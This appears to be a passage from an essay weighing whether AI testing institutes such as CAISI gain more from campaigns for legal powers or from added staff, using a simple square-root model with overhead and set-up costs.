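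This objection applies to staff as well, since a government can cut a budget more easily than it can repeal a statute. The NRC lost a sixth of its staff in two years but kept all its powers over reactor owners. The American testing centre has survived a change of administration, but the Trump administration changed its name and mission in 2025. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte calls it unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" and proposes a law to make the centre permanent. Such a law would protect the staff's jobs and mission even if it gave them no powers over developers, so a campaign for legislation may also win some security for the staff it was competing with.

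A poorly targeted power can also do harm, as when the June order deprived allies of a tool for cyber defence. To include this in the model, suppose new powers have a 70 percent chance of adding 1 and a 30 percent chance of subtracting 0.5. Their expected value is then 0.55, and the break-even chance for the institute with b = 1 rises from 20 to about 36 percent.

Legal powers can do harm even without a bad order, because developers may show testers less once the testers can punish them. If the institute with b = 4 lost a quarter of its influence this way, gaining powers worth 1 would leave it where it started. The Commons committee proposed putting the powers in a separate regulator to avoid this loss.

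The powers may still be worth granting despite these risks. Officials are less likely to issue a badly aimed order if they have good technical advice, so the risk of misuse depends partly on how many competent testers they can consult and whether they listen. A donor should therefore check what the proposed law says before paying for the campaign. A narrow right of access to models before release has less potential to do harm than a general power to shut them down, but it would also prevent less harm.

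### Bodies that are too small

The square root makes the first member of staff the most valuable, which is probably wrong for a very small body. An institute needs secure computers, testing software, managers and lawyers before it can examine its first frontier model. The forum writer saulius (2020) makes the same argument about charitable causes in *A cause can be too neglected*. People who start work on an unstudied problem must build the knowledge themselves, train beginners without experienced colleagues, and persuade supporters to care about something new. The return on each additional worker therefore rises at first and falls only later.

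Overhead staff can reverse the model's result for a small institute. With the original formula, an institute with 40 staff and b = 1 would expect to gain more from a campaign for powers than from hiring 44 more staff if the campaign's chance of success was above 45 percent. But if the first 30 staff were needed just to keep the institute running, the effect would be (b + a) × √(S − 30). The 44 extra staff would then add about 4.2, and powers would add only 3.2 because so few people would be free to use them. Hiring would be the better choice even if the campaign were certain to succeed.

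CAISI, with a few dozen staff, could be in this position. At its present budget of $10 million a year, it would need more than 15 years to pay even the lowest set-up cost that the Federation of American Scientists estimated for the larger centre. One extra tester would not change much, but a grant that covered the whole facility might.

A commenter replied to saulius that set-up costs belong in solvability, because they reduce what a small increase in resources can achieve. That is correct by definition, and saulius accepted it but said it was easier to think directly about what the money would pay for. The commenter also suggested judging an investment of a stated size, since a large one may cover set-up costs that a small one would not. A government setting a budget can compare investments of different sizes, but a single job applicant can't change the budget.

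80,000 Hours doubts that rising returns are common across whole fields, but thinks they may occur within organizations. AI testing is an example of the latter. The British institute has already paid many of its set-up costs, and its agreement with CAISI provides for sharing research and model testing. If CAISI could use British software and methods, it would need fewer people to become effective, though it would still need its own secure facility for any test that requires a model's weights.
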